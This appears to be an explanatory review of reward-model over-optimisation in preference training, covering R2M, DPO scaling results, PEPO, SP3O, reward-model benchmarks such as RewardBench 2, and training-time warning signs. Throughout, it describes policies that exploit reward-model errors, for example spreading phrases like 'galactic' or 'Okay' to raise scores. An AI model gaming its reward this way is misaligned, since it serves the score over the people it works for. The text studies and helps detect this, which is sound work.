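*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without new human feedback. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes a reply. After each policy update, the system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring replies in each group, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

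Adding R2M to RLOO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the states contained useful information.

R2M risks training the reward model on its own mistakes. If the model gives an exploit a score of 3 and a good reply a score of 1, the exploit becomes the preferred reply, and training widens the gap. Huang and colleagues did not use a gold reward model to track the true reward as the policy moved further from its starting point, so the higher win rates don't show that R2M delays the eventual fall in true reward. This test is more important because R2M also encouraged larger policy changes in their runs.

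### Removing the reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. As weaker penalties let the models move further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, much as with PPO. Many runs with weak penalties peaked after only a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, while the smallest model over-optimised almost immediately with all three methods.

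This is partly because the DPO loss depends only on how the policy changes the odds between the two replies in a comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A and B a probability of 10% each, and raters prefer A. One trained policy could give A 19.8% and B 0.2%, and another could give A 1% and B 0.01%. Both make A about 100 times as likely as B, so the loss is almost the same. But the second policy moves 19 percentage points of probability to other replies, about which the comparison gives no information. Those replies may be good. Rafailov and colleagues found that policies improved while preferred replies lost some probability, and that win rates fell only when those replies lost too much.

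In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues propose PEPO, a cautious version of DPO. It splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains a policy on each and favours replies that have a reasonable probability under every policy. Suppose two policies assign the following probabilities to a good reply, a plain reply and an exploit.

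| Reply | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Plain | 10% | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| Exploit | 40% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

PEPO uses the last column, apart from a correction for each prompt. To sample from this distribution, it can draw a reply from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lower figure divided by that policy's own figure. This slows generation, especially when the policies disagree. The result also isn't a single network that could be trained further.

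The guarantee limits how much worse PEPO can be than any chosen target policy. With N comparisons, the limit is proportional to √(C/N), where C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the target from the policy that generated the data. C is small if the target's replies are common in the data, even when many bad replies are missing. The limit for DPO depends on the largest C of any policy, including policies that produce only replies missing from the data.

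The proof treats every prompt and reply as a separate table entry, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of possible replies. For real text this number is so large that the guarantee is almost uninformative. The experiments are better evidence. DPO's win rate rose and then dropped over several passes through the data, while PEPO's levelled off when it used two or three policies. At its best, PEPO beat the initial Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO, the chi-squared method from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Using more policies could make results worse because each one had fewer comparisons to learn from.

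SP3O collects comparisons throughout training, so it needs neither a reward model nor a critic. It estimates how much better one segment is than another from the log-odds of the rater's preference, then makes the actions in the better segment more likely. There is no fixed reward model for the policy to move away from, but the policy can still exploit the raters' errors.

The method needs a very large number of answers. In the simulated robot tests of Assmus and colleagues, a program answered each question 50 times to estimate the preference probability. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 20 steps, their settings imply about 112,500 answers per policy update and 11 million for the whole run. Christiano and colleagues needed at most 1,400 answers for a robot task. In SP3O's language-model test, the same classifier generated the preferences and measured the result, so the test couldn't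 have detected a policy that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

### Why test accuracy is a weak guide

Developers want to identify a bad reward model before they train a policy on it. The usual test is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred reply higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed differently. In experiments by Baldo and colleagues, retraining changed the reward model's accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%, but policies exploited the two versions in mostly different ways.

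One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proved that policy-gradient training is slow if the scores of the policy's replies have low variance.

| Reply | True reward | Accurate but flat model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Excellent | 1.1 | 0.02 | 1.8 |

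The first reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, but its scores have a variance of 0.00007. The second ranks one pair incorrectly, and its scores have a variance of 0.81. In a simple policy-gradient method, each update changes the logarithm of a reply's weight by the reply's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Five updates with the first model raise the average true reward from 0.70 to 0.71, while five with the second raise it to 0.97. With unlimited updates and no KL penalty, the first model would eventually lead to a higher true reward than the second, because the policy would converge to the excellent reply.

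Multiplying the flat model's scores by 100 may not be enough, because systems often rescale rewards across a whole batch, whose spread can come mainly from differences between prompts. For example, if two replies to one prompt score 5.00 and 5.01 and two replies to another score −5.00 and −4.99, dividing by the overall standard deviation of about 5 makes the useful differences within each prompt even smaller. GRPO rescales within each prompt, which solves this problem but can also magnify noise.

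The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that distinguishes bad replies from average ones can guide a weak policy well, but it may give nearly equal scores to all of a better policy's replies. So no single score can rank reward models for every policy. High variance also doesn't show that a reward model is good, since one that wildly overrates some replies will have high variance too.

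### Better benchmarks

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks correlated weakly with the performance of trained policies. They recommend that correct and incorrect replies differ as little as possible except in correctness, because otherwise a reward model can rank them by length or style. They also recommend taking replies from many different language models and comparing a wide range of correct and incorrect replies in each test, instead of a single pair.

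The last recommendation matters because optimisation searches for the reply with the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks a correct reply above any one incorrect reply 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would then rank the correct reply above all of 20 incorrect ones only 36% of the time. A test with one pair per prompt would still show 95% accuracy.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, in 2025. In most of its tasks, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on the first version. The scores predicted results with best-of-n sampling well, but a high score was not enough for good results with PPO, which also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

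A benchmark can also focus too much on over-optimisation. Kim and colleagues found that test designs that correlated extremely highly with over-optimisation were worse at predicting some other measures of policy performance. They therefore recommend using over-optimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the only goal.

### What to watch during training

No test on existing replies can cover everything a policy will later write, so developers also have to monitor the training run. Each sign in the table can help detect some problems but not others.

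| What to watch | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge or benchmark | Its score falls while the learned reward rises | Errors that it shares with the reward model |
| The learned reward | It passes a level at which earlier runs went wrong | Exploits with lower scores |
| KL divergence | It rises quickly | Rare replies that do great harm |
| The critic's loss | It jumps or stays high | Exploits whose reward the critic predicts accurately |
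| Several reward models | They disagree more than before | Errors that all of them share |
| Phrases and themes | One spreads across unrelated prompts | Mistakes in content that vary from reply to reply |
| Held-out comparisons | Loss or accuracy gets worse | Errors on replies that only the current policy writes |

The learned reward at which over-optimisation begins has to be determined from experience with the same reward model. In one set of runs by Fu and colleagues, several methods began to fail at a score of about 6. When they converted scores into predicted preferences over the starting model's replies, the predictions matched the judge's win rates fairly well at first but became unreliable above 80%.

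Averages can also hide the first signs of over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards after putting both on the same scale. At high KL divergences, the distributions moved apart in every round, even when their averages were close. This check needs true scores for the same replies, so it would be expensive with human raters.

Repetition is easier to see. In Baldo and colleagues' runs without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". Repetition also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of story-writing traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Someone reading only a few replies at a time could miss this, because nothing is wrong with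 a single reply that starts with "Okay".

Held-out comparisons are a poor guide to when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best policy available. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

The most direct check is to ask people to compare the policy's new replies with the starting model's. But detecting a drop in the win rate from 60% to 55%, at two standard errors, takes about 780 comparisons per checkpoint. Testing 20 checkpoints would take 15,600 comparisons, nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues used to train an Atari agent.
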